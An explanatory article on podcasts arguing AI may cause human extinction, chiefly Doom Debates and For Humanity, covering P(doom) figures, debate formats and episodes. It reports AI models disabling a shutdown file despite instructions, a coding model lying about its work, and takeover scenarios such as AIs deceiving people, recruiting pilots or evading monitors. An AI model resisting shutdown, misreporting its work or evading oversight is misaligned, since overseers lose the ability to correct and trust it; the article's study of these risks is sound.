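# Podcasts that argue AI may cause human extinction: Doom Debates, For Humanity and similar shows

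## What are these podcasts, and where did they come from?

For Humanity and Doom Debates are podcasts, also on YouTube as video, whose hosts argue that advanced AI may well kill everyone and that the public should hear about the risk. John Sherman, a former television journalist, started For Humanity in late 2023. Liron Shapira, a software founder, started Doom Debates in mid-2024. A few smaller shows have followed, most of them from Sherman's group, the AI Risk Network.

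These podcasts all discuss extinction risk from AI, the possibility that AI systems more capable than people will kill all of humanity. The hosts mostly mean superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every mental task, rather than today's chatbots. At a live event in June 2026, Shapira (2026) made the case in three claims: such AI is coming soon, its makers will fail to make the first versions reliably pursue what people want (to "align" them), and even aligned superintelligences would settle into an equilibrium that is lethal for humans.

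For most of the past twenty years, the argument that AI may cause human extinction circulated in a small online community. By September 2026 it had spread well beyond that community. That month the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accusing it and its rival OpenAI of building something that could kill everyone on earth, and The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026) turned doomsday scenarios into a tournament for an audience that mostly comes for sport and television.

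### What a P(doom) measures

Hosts of these shows usually ask guests for their P(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Doom Debates has a theme song for the question. The term began as shorthand among the rationalists, an online community centred on the forum LessWrong, and spread in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that published P(doom) figures run from about 99%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Some of that spread is real disagreement, and some comes from people answering different questions.

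*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, as giving a 46% chance of doom. The same column lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the extinction argument, at over 95%. But Christiano's number, from an April 2023 post, covers any way in which humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of mass death at about 20%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that "doom" can mean catastrophe, extinction or permanent loss of power, and that many experts give no time frame. Before Shapira had a show, his posts about Christiano's "fifty percent" went viral on Twitter, which left less room for such caveats.

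Time spans matter just as much. Sherman's P(doom) is 75–80% over two to five years, according to the notes to an April 2026 episode of the AI Risk Network's *For Humanity*. Shapira's is about 50% over roughly twenty years. The totals differ by 25 to 30 points, but spread evenly over the years, Shapira's figure is about 3.4% a year and Sherman's is 24% or more. The even spread is only for comparison, since Shapira expects the dangerous threshold within a few years. Even critics of the number can lose track of its time span. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, who put the chance that AI kills all humans at over 10% "within the next decade", and a few lines later gives the deadline as 2030.

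P(doom) figures can also depend on unstated conditions. In February 2026 Shapira spoke to the Frame Fellowship, a San Francisco programme that trains people who make videos about AI safety, and the fellows took turns giving their P(doom). One said 80% if humanity builds superintelligence, but probably lower overall because humanity could still decide not to build it. Another had not thought about it enough to have one, and Shapira told him he should get one that day.

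Surveys of experts have the same problem. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues put several versions of the question to 2,778 AI researchers. Asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline, respondents gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A version limited to the next hundred years produced a mean of 14.4%. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50% when the organisers of a Harvard event later put an adapted version to their audience. People who attend an event about AI risk are self-selected, and subscribers to a podcast about it presumably are too.

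Shendruk's larger complaint is that a P(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign", because nobody has measured anything and no agreed method exists. Shapira had already met this objection in a December 2023 interview, which he later republished as *Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates?* He replied that anyone making a decision under uncertainty needs some number, and that the order of magnitude is the informative part. A critic who laughs at 50% will usually concede that 0.01% is too low, he argued, so an honest estimate must lie somewhere between. This is a fair answer to people who refuse to estimate at all, but it does little to show that 50% is a better estimate than 15%. Shapira largely accepts this. He says his own figure could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, and he is content for others to stop at 10%. He is mainly concerned with disputing estimates close to zero.

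### Shows that argue a case

Many programmes cover AI and extinction. On the Media's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026), from the New York public radio producer WNYC Studios, is about the debate itself. Advocacy podcasts instead try to move their audience towards a belief or an action, and their makers state that purpose openly. The AI Risk Network, for example, tells potential donors that it educates the public to build pressure for regulation.

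In *Why I Started Doom Debates*, a talk to the Frame fellows, Shapira (2026) described two missions for the show: raising awareness of the risk, and giving society a forum where prominent people have to defend their views. The forum could in principle be neutral, but in practice Shapira asks guests why their P(doom) is not above 50%, as his is, and tries to change their minds. By August 2026, in *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?*, he gave the mission as lowering P(doom) through a media institution that offers high-quality debate. He also defends fearmongering, the usual accusation against such shows. He told the hosts of another podcast that it gets a bad rap, but that sometimes "you gotta call the fearmonger to deliver some fear."

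### For Humanity, late 2023

Sherman traces his show to a *Time* article he read in March 2023, shortly after the release of GPT-4. In it, Yudkowsky, who had founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the largest AI models. Sherman told Brockel Press, a site whose author is a friend of his, that he was an optimist who loved technology, and that the article changed his outlook on the future more than he had thought possible. The first episode was out by the start of November.

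Sherman had no technical background. He had worked in television news, where he won a Peabody Award at 29, a duPont-Columbia Award and a national Emmy, and then spent years running Storyfarm, a company that makes films and campaigns for clients. Both jobs show in the podcast. From the start he promised listeners that they would meet "the heroes and villains", as a producer would cast a story, and he cut trailers for his episodes. He also sought out ordinary people early on. In episode 7, which the AI Risk Network dates to 14 December 2023, he asked mothers what they thought about AI and human extinction, on the grounds that everyone had already heard from the tech experts.

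The journalism has limits, though. Sherman's launch pitch said that the makers of AI "openly admit" their work could kill all humans in as soon as two to ten years. Some of them have said similar things, but the pitch makes a range of guesses, many well below 50%, sound like a confession. The same line was still in the show's description in June 2026, with the two to ten years now counted from a later date.

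### Doom Debates, mid-2024

Shapira also came to the subject through Yudkowsky, but much more slowly. He had been reading Yudkowsky for close to twenty years, and thinks few people have read more of his work. He ran Relationship Hero, a relationship-coaching company, and argued about AI on Twitter (now X) in his spare time.

In 2023 the argument moved from text to live audio and video. George Hotz, a well-known hacker who had founded a self-driving software company, debated Yudkowsky and, a couple of weeks later, Shapira. Shapira recalls some viewers commenting that he had made the case better than Yudkowsky had. His recollection is better evidence of what motivated him than of who won.

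That September Shapira joined an audio debate on X with Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, two pseudonymous leaders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that wants AI developed faster. Much of the nearly four-hour recording is about whether an AI could improve itself in a rapid loop, which the debaters call "foom", and whether chaos, hardware limits and the slowness of the physical world would hold it back. Shapira released the recording on the *Doom Debates* feed around the end of 2025, and said the evening was one of the experiences that made him realise debating AI doom was his calling. He also reissued a 2023 debate there with Quintin Pope, a researcher who is far more hopeful about alignment.

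By then Shapira was also an activist. He joined PauseAI, a volunteer group that seeks an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and led chants through a megaphone at its protests. The television host Dr. Phil and Jubilee, a YouTube channel that stages arguments between people who disagree, invited him on to represent the "doomers", a label that critics use as an insult and Shapira uses for himself. He says he was a startup founder with a following and had no title that qualified him for this.

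Shapira finally decided to make a show because of other people's podcasts, which he told the Frame fellows he was "hate-listening" to. Someone like the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen would dismiss the danger on the grounds that AI is just math, the host would agree, and Shapira had no platform to answer from. That frustration led directly to his reaction episodes, in which he plays or quotes an absent person's argument and replies to it.

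He first planned to make a video version of his Twitter arguments, debating whoever turned up. After debating the economist Robin Hanson, the chemist Lee Cronin and Keith Duggar, co-host of a popular AI podcast, he decided that people with better credentials were not better debaters than he was. He then wanted to debate the heads of the AI companies. By early 2026 he had tweeted invitations to Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and neither had replied.

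### The shows that followed

Shapira admires Sherman but thinks he is "not really the debater type" and lets guests get away with bad opinions. The two now co-host Warning Shots, a weekly news recap, with Michael Zafiris, who runs an AI risk channel called Lethal Intelligence. The show runs on all three hosts' channels. The AI Risk Network's *Warning Shots* summarises an episode from about the start of June 2026 in which Shapira argued that AI would keep raising wages for now, while the other two doubted that the money would ever reach people who had lost their jobs.

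The network built its other new shows around particular audiences or topics. Unsafe Mode is for parents. The AI Risk Network's *Co-Host, Unsafe Mode* asked for a parent "gravely concerned about AI extinction risk" to co-host the show and required no expertise. Am I? differs from the other shows because it is about whether AI systems might be conscious, which can worry people who don't expect AI to kill anyone.

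| Show | Who presents it | Purpose | Latest dated activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| For Humanity | Sherman | Extinction risk from AI, for "regular people" | June 2026 |
| Doom Debates | Shapira | Debates with people who are less worried, plus reaction episodes | August 2026 |
| Warning Shots | Sherman, Shapira, Zafiris | Weekly recap of AI risk news | About the start of June 2026 |
| Unsafe Mode | Parents | What AI means for families, with practical safety steps | July 2025 (planned launch) |
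| Last Laugh | Sherman, with comedians | Breaking through denial with jokes | Autumn 2025 |
| Am I? | Researchers | Whether AI could be conscious | 2025 |

Doom Debates was active in the second half of 2026, with a full-time producer and two interns. For Humanity and Warning Shots were both publishing regularly at the start of that summer. There is less evidence about the other three shows, and it is unclear whether any of them was still running by the end of 2026. The AI Risk Network released the fourth episode of one of them, Last Laugh, on 24 October 2025 and at least one more after it.

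Few other people make comparable shows. Shapira told the Frame fellows that only he and Sherman said outright on their shows that P(doom) is high. He was promoting his own show at the time, but the fellows' work and views tended to support his claim. They included the maker of the French YouTube channel The Flares and a TikTok creator who covers AI and work, and most of those who gave a P(doom) put it well below his. The fellows wanted to explain AI safety, which doesn't require telling viewers that they will probably die. MIRI makes the full argument, but not in a weekly show.

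### Main dates

- March 2023: *Time* publishes Yudkowsky's article, and Sherman reads it online.
- 2023: Shapira debates Hotz and then, in September, the accelerationists.
- November 2023: For Humanity is on air.
- Mid-2024: Shapira starts Doom Debates.
- May 2025: Sherman takes a job at a nonprofit, as announced in the Center for AI Safety's *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*.
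- July 2025: The planned launch of Unsafe Mode falls on the 16th. Warning Shots probably begins the same month, since the AI Risk Network had reached episode 11 by 28 September.
- November 2025: Doom Debates releases a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the former White House adviser Dean Ball on banning superintelligence.
- April 2026: After an attack on Altman's property, Shapira, in *Doom Debates!*, debates an engineer who blames Yudkowsky's rhetoric.
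- 6 June 2026: Shapira defends his three claims against a live audience at the LessOnline conference in Berkeley.
- August 2026: Shapira appeals for donations to keep Doom Debates going at its current pace until the end of the year.
- 8 September 2026: Coxon resigns from Anthropic, and the extinction argument becomes mainstream news.

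## How does a Doom Debates episode argue its case?

Debates on the show usually last one to two hours and follow much the same order. Shapira opens with a short clip, introduces the guest and asks for their P(doom). He then tries to find which claim in his own argument the guest rejects. He calls this argument the doom train. Each claim is a stop where someone can "get off" by rejecting it, and accepting every claim leads to the last station, a high P(doom).

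### From the opening clip to the close

*Dr. Mike Israetel Returns to Debate* (Shapira, 2026) opens with a 48-second clip from later in the conversation, in which Shapira argues with Mike Israetel, an exercise scientist and social media personality who also makes videos about the future of AI. Israetel mocks the idea of a superintelligence that can't stop itself making paperclips. Shapira answers that such an AI would always be one turn of the steering wheel from disaster, and seconds later he warns about a superintelligence with a thousand nuclear weapons. In the full recording, the first and last of those lines are about seventy minutes apart, but the editing makes them sound like a single argument. The clip ends after Israetel asks how an AI would get the weapons and before Shapira answers.

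Shapira used a more personal hook for an episode with Asian Dad Energy, a YouTuber who had complained about "scammers and grifters" profiting from AI doom. The clip ends with Shapira asking, "Are you calling me a scammer?"

The P(doom) question and its theme song usually follow within a few minutes. With Israetel they came after fourteen minutes, because he first assessed videos of Shapira doing pull-ups and deadlifts, and the two agreed that people should get used to taking advice from AI. By then, viewers had seen that the two got on well and both expected superintelligence soon, which made it harder to attribute their disagreement to ignorance or ill will.

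Shapira brings an outline to his debates. In *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, a July 2025 conversation with the hosts of the podcast The Bayesian Conspiracy, he said that he goes through a typical guest's writing and earlier interviews, and that he asks specialists to help draft the outline. Before debating Robin Hanson, he reread Hanson's work and recorded practice episodes. In one, he argued Hanson's side in an "ideological Turing test", which means presenting an opponent's view well enough to pass for someone who holds it.

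During the debate, Shapira mostly restates what the guest has said, often ending with "correct?", and moves on once they agree. Sometimes the guest rejects his version. When Israetel said that killing everybody would not be superintelligent behaviour, Shapira took him to mean that intelligence makes an AI kind to humans. Israetel replied that he meant even a ruthless AI would get more value out of living humans than dead ones. When Shapira attributed nearly the same belief to the pseudonymous writer Lumpenspace, that "the arc of intelligence bends toward morality", Lumpenspace said no several times. These corrections help listeners by bringing out the guest's actual reason. They also show how readily Shapira treats a new objection as one he can already answer.

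The paraphrasing is meant to find a crux, a claim on which the rest of the disagreement depends. In the episode with Lumpenspace, the segment on cruxes began after 47 minutes, only eight minutes before the closing statements. In an episode with Stephen Casper, a researcher who wants taxes and regulation to keep AI companies in check, Shapira reached a crux after 13 minutes when it emerged that Casper thinks the ceiling on intelligence might not be very high. Shapira then tried to change his mind with a thought experiment about a data centre from 2126.

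At the end, Shapira usually sums up where he and the guest agree, and may ask whether the guest's estimate of the probability of doom has changed. He gave Israetel the last word in their second debate, but their first, *Mike Israetel vs. Liron Shapira* (Shapira, 2025), released on 8 May 2025, ended with an outro of about six minutes by Shapira. After debating Hanson, he recorded a separate analysis episode and published a written version of it, with highlights, in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate*. This gives the host a second closing speech, which the guest has to answer elsewhere.

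### The claims on the doom train

In June 2025 Shapira released an episode listing 83 stops on the train, grouped under broader headings. The first six headings are that human-level AI isn't coming soon, that AI can't go far beyond human intelligence, that it won't be a physical threat, that intelligence yields moral goodness, that the development process is safe, and that capabilities will rise at a manageable pace. Each heading is a sceptic's belief, so a guest who agrees with one gets off the train there. By the second Israetel debate, he had sorted the stops into reasons AI couldn't kill everyone and reasons it wouldn't.

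Shapira himself isn't certain of doom. In July 2025 he said that his 50% estimate would rise to about 75% if he knew that AI better than humans at steering events was definitely coming. If doom requires such an AI, the two figures imply a two-thirds chance that somebody builds one (0.5 ÷ 0.75). That leaves about a 33% chance that nobody builds it and a 17% chance that somebody does and humanity survives. Most of his hope therefore rests on a pause or delay, and less on the technology turning out to be safe.

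Shapira bases his argument that superintelligence is near mainly on trends and other people's forecasts, and claims no special insight into dates. Hanson objects that earlier AI booms ended in "winters" and this one probably will too. At the LessOnline conference in June 2026, a challenger called Igor argued that each advance takes exponentially more electricity, and that a godlike AI might need more than the world can supply. Shapira replied that a human brain runs on 20 watts, so intelligence can't inherently need that much, and that machines have beaten biology on efficiency before, as solar panels have beaten leaves. Igor then said he didn't expect such an AI before 2032, and Shapira called that soon. He told a later challenger that even 2050 would be "pretty soon". Defining "soon" so broadly makes the claim easy to defend but less urgent. Igor had also suggested that humans might already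 be close to the maximum possible intelligence, but the audience ended his turn before Shapira had dealt with that.

The next main claim is what philosophers call the orthogonality thesis, that you can infer little about a system's goals from its intelligence. Peter Clarke, a podcaster, objected at LessOnline that people value life more as they become more intelligent, so a superintelligence should value it more still. Shapira answered that any AI that is good at planning could be given the condition "all humans are dead", compare the world with that condition, and work to close the gap. If such a machine could exist, intelligence alone doesn't guarantee goodness. But the example shows only that a murderous superintelligence is possible, and Shapira needs further arguments to show that it is likely.

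One of those is instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it reach that goal. Some guests don't see why an AI would do this, and the behavior of today's chatbots seems to support their doubt. In July 2025 Shapira replied that language models stay pleasant partly because they can't do much damage. He said they still needed people to push them along and correct them, and that systems that pursue outcomes by themselves would be different. He drew on the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, who expects a later kind of AI that works more like a brain and lacks the reassuring properties of language models.

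That reply has become harder to sustain. By May 2026 Shapira was telling Israetel that Claude, Anthropic's AI, could work for twenty hours and deliver a complete website, yet he still thought current systems did far more good than harm. Greater ability had not made them behave worse, at least up to that point. Shapira says he would change his mind if AIs could steer large projects better than the best humans with no sign of doom. That is a real test, but by his own account, if he is right, the result would come too late to help anyone.

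The last main claim is that developers will fail to control what they build. Shapira compares alignment testing to an exam. Developers judge a model mostly by its answers, but a student can get an A by spotting clues in the questions without learning the subject. Shapira says Yann LeCun disagrees that developers will fail, because he sees alignment as an engineering problem that people will work on until they succeed. At LessOnline, a challenger called Ishan asked why an AI would be hiding anything. He argued that a model starts blank, and that when Claude lies about having written good code, its makers have accidentally trained it to do so.

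Shapira said he wanted to stop psychoanalysing today's Claude. He compared the present to the time before life on Earth, when nobody could have pointed to a self-replicating organism, and predicted that self-replicating superintelligent programs would spread in the same way. Ishan asked for evidence, and the audience moved on while Shapira was still answering. He may have done better to stay with current models and argue that if developers can accidentally train a coding model to lie, they can accidentally train something far more capable to do worse. That argument doesn't assume a hidden wish to kill.

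### Two debates with Mike Israetel

Israetel is an unusually useful opponent because he accepts so much of Shapira's argument. In their first debate, which Shapira calls the show's most popular episode, they spent about 24 minutes on whether a superintelligence would keep humans around to study. They restated their positions in a second debate a year later. Israetel thinks even a completely selfish AI would preserve life on Earth, because it is the most complex thing in the solar system and studying it would prepare the AI for whatever it meets elsewhere, perhaps hostile aliens. Shapira expects a selfish AI to turn the planet into a factory for space probes that runs too hot for humans to survive.

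Israetel gave his latest P(doom) as a string of zeros with a one somewhere at the end. Shapira started with a modest scenario, in which China's government makes a breakthrough and dominates everyone else. Israetel replied that American intelligence agencies would quickly steal the algorithm, that turning it into military power would take years, and that four American companies were already too evenly matched for one AI to get far ahead. The scenario was an odd choice because Chinese domination would fall far short of human extinction.

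Shapira and Israetel hardly differed on whether AI could kill everyone. Israetel said it couldn't yet, because one person could shut it down, but that by the early to mid 2030s it might be able to, using an engineered virus or tiny drones. He doubted it would try while it still depended on people to mine lithium and run factories. Shapira pointed out that an AI can already pay or persuade people to act for it. Israetel accepted that, and said nobody would stop a superintelligence that really wanted to kill humanity.

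The rest of the debate was about whether an AI would want to. Shapira's main argument was what he calls the goal engine. A car's engine works equally well whichever way the steering wheel points. Similarly, he said, most of an AI's intelligence is a general ability to find ways to reach outcomes, and a relatively small part directs that ability towards good behaviour. He argued that if somebody removes that part, or a programmer flips a minus sign, the AI will use its full ability to bring about something terrible.

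Israetel replied that a superintelligence would know what its makers had intended, so it would notice the flipped sign and query it. He also argued that an AI that one wrong character could turn murderous would be so easy to hack that people could stop it. Shapira answered the first point by saying that "the right thing" itself depends on steering, since a serial killer can stop, check whether he should be strangling someone, and conclude that he should. This is a strong answer, because an AI could understand human intentions perfectly and have no reason to follow them. He had less to say to the second point, arguing only that a faulty system might already be running and defending itself before anyone noticed.

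Shapira also struggled to explain why the decency of current models would disappear. He said future AI would have a ruthless, game-playing side, like AlphaGo, the program that beat champions at Go with moves nobody understood. This side wouldn't connect to the part that reasons about morality. Israetel asked why the link would break, and Shapira admitted that he hadn't yet made a convincing enough case. He returned to the subject an hour later and referred viewers to his episode with Byrnes, but he never fully answered Israetel's question.

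They then argued about whether good AIs could contain a bad one. Shapira said one badly steered system would be enough. Israetel replied that it would face every other superintelligence and have less computing power than they did, and that network security had so far won on the internet. Shapira said this might change because talented hackers have mostly preferred a good salary to prison, and AI removes the need for their talent. He added that an AI could also get around computer security by deceiving people, for example over the phone. He conceded that defence might still win online, and moved on to the thousand nuclear weapons. Asked how an AI would get them, he said that he wasn't superintelligent, but that a grandmaster can find a win in a position that looks hopeless to anyone else. He eventually suggested that the AI could use an online movement to recruit the pilots at one base.

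The grandmaster analogy is a fair warning against relying on one's own imagination, but it is very hard to argue against, because any gap in the story can be filled by saying a superintelligence would work it out. Israetel made an assumption too, repeatedly saying that "we" would have more superintelligence on our side, when the question was whether anybody could build one that stayed on our side. Shapira noticed this and listed what had to go right within about fourteen years.

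Shapira's clearest win was on economics. Israetel argued that an AI would trade with people because of comparative advantage, the principle associated with the economist David Ricardo that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can build 100 robots or mine 100 tonnes of ore in a day, and a human team can build one robot or mine ten tonnes. To mine a tonne of ore, the AI gives up one robot it could have built, while the humans give up only a tenth of a robot. If the AI trades half a robot for each tonne the humans mine, both sides gain.

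Shapira objected that Ricardo's theory compares only trading with not trading, and leaves out the option of taking the island and putting a better factory on it. Israetel said conquest uses resources too, but he agreed that by 2040 human work would be worth very little to an AI. Shapira then said they no longer had much to argue about.

Near the end, Shapira said he found it strange that Israetel rejected the argument for doom at so many points. Israetel explained that this was how he reached his number. If each of his reasons has a 1% chance of being wrong, then three of them all fail only one time in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). This arithmetic works only if the reasons fail independently, but several of his rest on the same assumption, that a superintelligence will reason calmly about its long-term interests and conclude that humans are worth keeping. If that assumption has a 5% chance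 of being false, and each reason then has an even chance of failing, all three fail about 0.6% of the time, which is more than 6,000 times as often. Shapira had earlier asked him to go to 1% and then to 5%, but did not challenge the calculation.

He also did not challenge part of Israetel's utopia, in which AI might copy everyone into computers and then break up the Earth to make more computers. Plenty of people would call that doom. Some of the gap between Israetel's near-zero estimate and Shapira's 50% may exist because they disagree about whether humanity would survive being copied.

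### Interviews, reactions, call-ins and a crowd

Shapira can use a conversation with an ally to rethink his own position, which is hard to do while an opponent is attacking it. In *Jim Babcock's Mainline Doom Scenario*, he told Babcock, a programmer at LessWrong, that he had invited him to help clarify his own thoughts about how doom would most probably happen. Five days after releasing that episode in April 2025, Shapira released another about how his main scenario had changed because language models were useful and fairly safe. He now emphasised that early AIs might lose control of later, smarter ones. The drawback of such an interview is that neither person is looking for weak steps in the argument.

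In reaction episodes, Shapira can answer people who won't come on the show, line by line and at whatever length he likes. He spent nearly two hours on an interview in which Emmett Shear, briefly the head of OpenAI, described a new approach to alignment, and more than an hour on "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He discussed the essay with Harlan Stewart of MIRI, who shares his view of the danger. One segment was about "low blows" and another about a "strawman" they thought Amodei had used against people like them. Stewart could improve the criticism, but neither man was likely to argue Amodei's side as Amodei would, so listeners who want to judge the exchange need to read the essay as well.

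The call-in shows give some of that control to the audience. In May 2026 Shapira broadcast live on three Fridays in a row, for more than two hours each time, mixing AI news with questions and callers. In *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You*, he spent about 19 minutes with a caller who asked whether the goal-engine argument works. On another stream he gave a viewer 35 minutes to discuss whether Yudkowsky's whole thesis is credible. Regular viewers know his arguments well, so they can go straight to the parts they find weak, which a guest hearing the goal-engine argument for the first time can't do.

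For LessOnline, Shapira borrowed Jubilee's "Surrounded" format, in which one person faces a circle of opponents. He had fifteen minutes to defend each of three claims. Challengers queued to debate him one at a time, and when half the audience raised flags, his producer called the next person. Each claim therefore faced several unrelated objections, and Shapira, unusually, didn't decide when an exchange ended. But the format also cut off the better exchanges. A challenger called Slava argued that future systems will be teams of AIs exchanging readable messages, like departments in a company, and that other AIs could monitor them. Shapira agreed that such a system would be easier to inspect, but said that a program bent on copying itself would avoid being readable. The flags went up before they discussed whether the monitors would catch such a program in time.

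Clarke later interviewed him in a less hurried conversation. *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)* (Shapira, 2026) reposts the notes to that interview, which give his P(foom), or probability of rapid AI self-improvement, as 10%. In July 2025 he had called foom the most likely route to doom. He may have changed his mind or be using the word more narrowly.

### Where the burden of proof falls

Steven Zuber, a co-host of The Bayesian Conspiracy, told Shapira that he likes having the claims laid out. He used to give people at parties the whole case for AI risk, but now he asks which claim they first disagree with, so he doesn't have to explain things they already accept. In the Israetel debate, laying out the claims made it clear that the two men barely disagree about how powerful AI will become, though a listener who knew only their P(doom) figures would assume they did.

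But Shapira chooses the claims and their order, and has rehearsed his replies. By June 2026 his feed held 167 episodes, so most guests were raising objections he had heard many times. The other co-host, Eneasz Brodski, complained of "train fatigue" from hearing every stop in every episode, and suggested concentrating on each guest's one or two biggest stops. Shapira thought this was a good idea. It would save time but make a second problem worse.

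Asking people where they get off the train encourages them to name one decisive objection. Many people don't have one, though they may have several moderate doubts. Someone who gives each of five independent claims a 70% chance of being true thinks each is more likely true than not, but still ends up with a P(doom) of about 17% (0.7⁵) and has no obvious stop. The student Liam Robins dealt with this by giving a percentage at each stop. In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Shapira links to the post where Robins arrived at 3.38%, a figure Robins increased during the debate.

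The metaphor also makes doom the destination unless passengers find a reason to get off. Shapira calls the stops "hopium", hope taken as a drug. A sceptic could instead start from survival and require Shapira to prove each claim that leads to doom. Shapira and Israetel came close to debating this. Shapira said that a lot of things had to go right, in the right order, within fourteen years. Israetel said the reverse, that a great many things had to go wrong. Neither had an argument for where to start, and the conversation moved on to network security.

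Guests can also ask Shapira where he gets off the train. The political streamer Destiny did so in 2026, and they discussed the question for nearly nine minutes.

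## How does For Humanity try to reach people with no technical background?

Sherman wants people to discuss human extinction at home, as they would money or schools. In the notes to an October 2025 episode, the AI Risk Network gave his aim as making the risk "kitchen-table conversation on every street." He tries to make listeners feel that the danger concerns them and that they can do something about it, mostly without using anything like Shapira's doom train.

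### Plain speech and two teams

The show began with some technical teaching. Its second and third episodes, each about half an hour long and from November 2023, were about alignment and interpretability, the effort to understand what happens inside an AI model. Yudkowsky and other researchers described today's systems as black boxes, and Sherman put the problem in everyday language. The AI Risk Network wrote in the notes that the makers of AI have no idea how to give it human values: "You know, stuff like, don't kill humans."

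The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the nonprofit that hired Sherman in 2025, also favours plain speech. Its *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends saying "human extinction" rather than "existential risk", and talking about keeping AIs under human control rather than about alignment. It also recommends avoiding hyperbole and starting from real incidents, such as deepfake frauds that fooled executives. Sherman already used everyday words, but he has been less careful about hyperbole.

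Sherman's sixth episode, from December 2023, was a commentary on the Munk Debate, a public event held in Toronto that June. Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued that AI could wipe out humanity. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against them, doubting that the danger was real. Sherman renamed the sides "Team Save Us" and "Team Kill Us". The names help a newcomer follow an argument among strangers, but "Team Kill Us" misrepresents LeCun and Mitchell's position and gives listeners a reason to distrust them before hearing their arguments.

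Sherman also relies heavily on testimony, because most of his listeners can't check a technical argument. In October 2025 he interviewed Stuart Russell, co-author of a well-known AI textbook, who said the head of a major AI company had told him the best hope for a good future was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Sherman put the remark in the episode's title. Russell was recounting a private conversation, however, and didn't name the executive. The remark was also about what might prompt the world to act in time, and wasn't an admission that the company's product will kill everyone.

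Sherman usually asks listeners to do something, though his requests have changed. In the show's notes in early 2025, he invited people to email him, donate, and support PauseAI or another protest group, StopAI. That August and September, the notes linked to a CAIS page with a demand for AI safety laws. By early 2026, the requests in the notes were mostly to subscribe.

### Four episodes from 2023 to 2026

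In "Moms Talk AI Extinction Risk", from December 2023, Sherman tried to make parents angry. The episode notes accused "30-something tech dudes" of wrongly believing they had permission to "toy with killing our children". This argument about consent is the episode's best. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can still object to a company imposing that risk on their children without asking, and they need no technical knowledge to do so.

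The episode's claim about the odds was much weaker. The network called the end of all life on earth the "probable outcome" and insisted that the show was neither journalism nor opinion because it only combined existing facts. But whether extinction is probable is a matter of opinion, and few of the AI researchers in Katja Grace's survey that year would have agreed that it is. Sherman also promised, in general terms, to tell listeners how they could "help save humanity".

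Two years later, in December 2025, he spoke to Bill Foster, a US congressman and former physicist at Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory. The episode's title introduced Foster as "The Congressman Who Gets AI Extinction Risk". Foster explained why Congress can't respond quickly enough, compared the scale of the danger to that of nuclear weapons, and discussed whether governments could verify what people were using large numbers of AI chips for. One obstacle to verification is anonymous, encrypted computing, which could let a rogue group or a rogue AI run programs without anyone knowing.

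This policy interview demanded far more of a "regular" listener than the mothers' episode did, and gave that listener less to do. The suggestions in the notes were to follow Foster's work and subscribe to the network, neither of which directly helps to get chips verified.

In February 2026 Sherman interviewed Dorothy Bartomeo, a mechanic and mother of five who called a version of ChatGPT her "AI husband". She had started using it for help with coding and fallen in love with what she described as its personality layer. When OpenAI replaced the model, she felt grief and panic, contacted crisis support and spoke to her doctor. She also talked about building a robot body for an AI partner. The episode began by advising listeners to seek professional help if the subject distressed them. It invited sympathy for her and unease about the product.

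The episode hardly discussed extinction. Whether human-level AI would help or harm humanity was near the end of the list of topics, and the notes recommended the episode to anyone wondering whether AI risk was overblown. People's attachment to chatbots is relevant to the question of control, since a company will find it harder to switch off a model that people love. But Bartomeo's experience is evidence that such attachment happens, not that a much more capable AI would or wouldn't kill people.

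The June 2026 interview with Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic employee who runs Palisade Research, offered evidence closer to the show's subject. Ladish's team gave AI models maths problems on a virtual computer, then told them partway through that the machine was about to shut down. Models found the file that controlled the shutdown and disabled it so they could finish. The researchers then explicitly told the models to allow the shutdown even if tasks remained. According to the AI Risk Network, the models still rewrote the file a meaningful share of the time.

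A listener can understand this experiment without knowing how a model works, and it shows that a plain instruction to stop may fail. Ladish didn't think the behaviour was catastrophic today, and said current models don't yet appear to have strong long-term goals. He also described many people at the AI companies as sincere and blamed incentives that reward speed, a much milder view than the label "Team Kill Us" suggests. Sherman pointed to towns that had stopped data centres as proof that the public isn't powerless. The network ended its notes with Ladish's reasons for hope.

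Sherman also tries to show that people can live with the belief he wants them to adopt. He had earlier discussed with the host of the podcast Consistently Candid what it was like to encounter the argument for the first time. In April 2026 he told the documentary maker Daniel Roher that he was in the best mental state of his life, despite his high P(doom). He described walking around Baltimore's harbour and feeling more appreciative of being alive. People who avoid the subject because it is too frightening may find this more persuasive than hearing from another expert.

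### "Why would an AI want to kill us?"

Shapira answers that an AI will remove people who are in the way of its goals, even if it doesn't hate them.

Sherman asked Roher why, if curiosity is at the core of intelligence, a system a million times smarter than humans would tolerate being controlled by them. In a May 2026 episode, he made a similar argument to Elena Schlossberg, a campaigner against data centres in Virginia. He told her that an AI designed to learn and explore won't stay inside its guardrails once it is vastly more intelligent than the people overseeing it.

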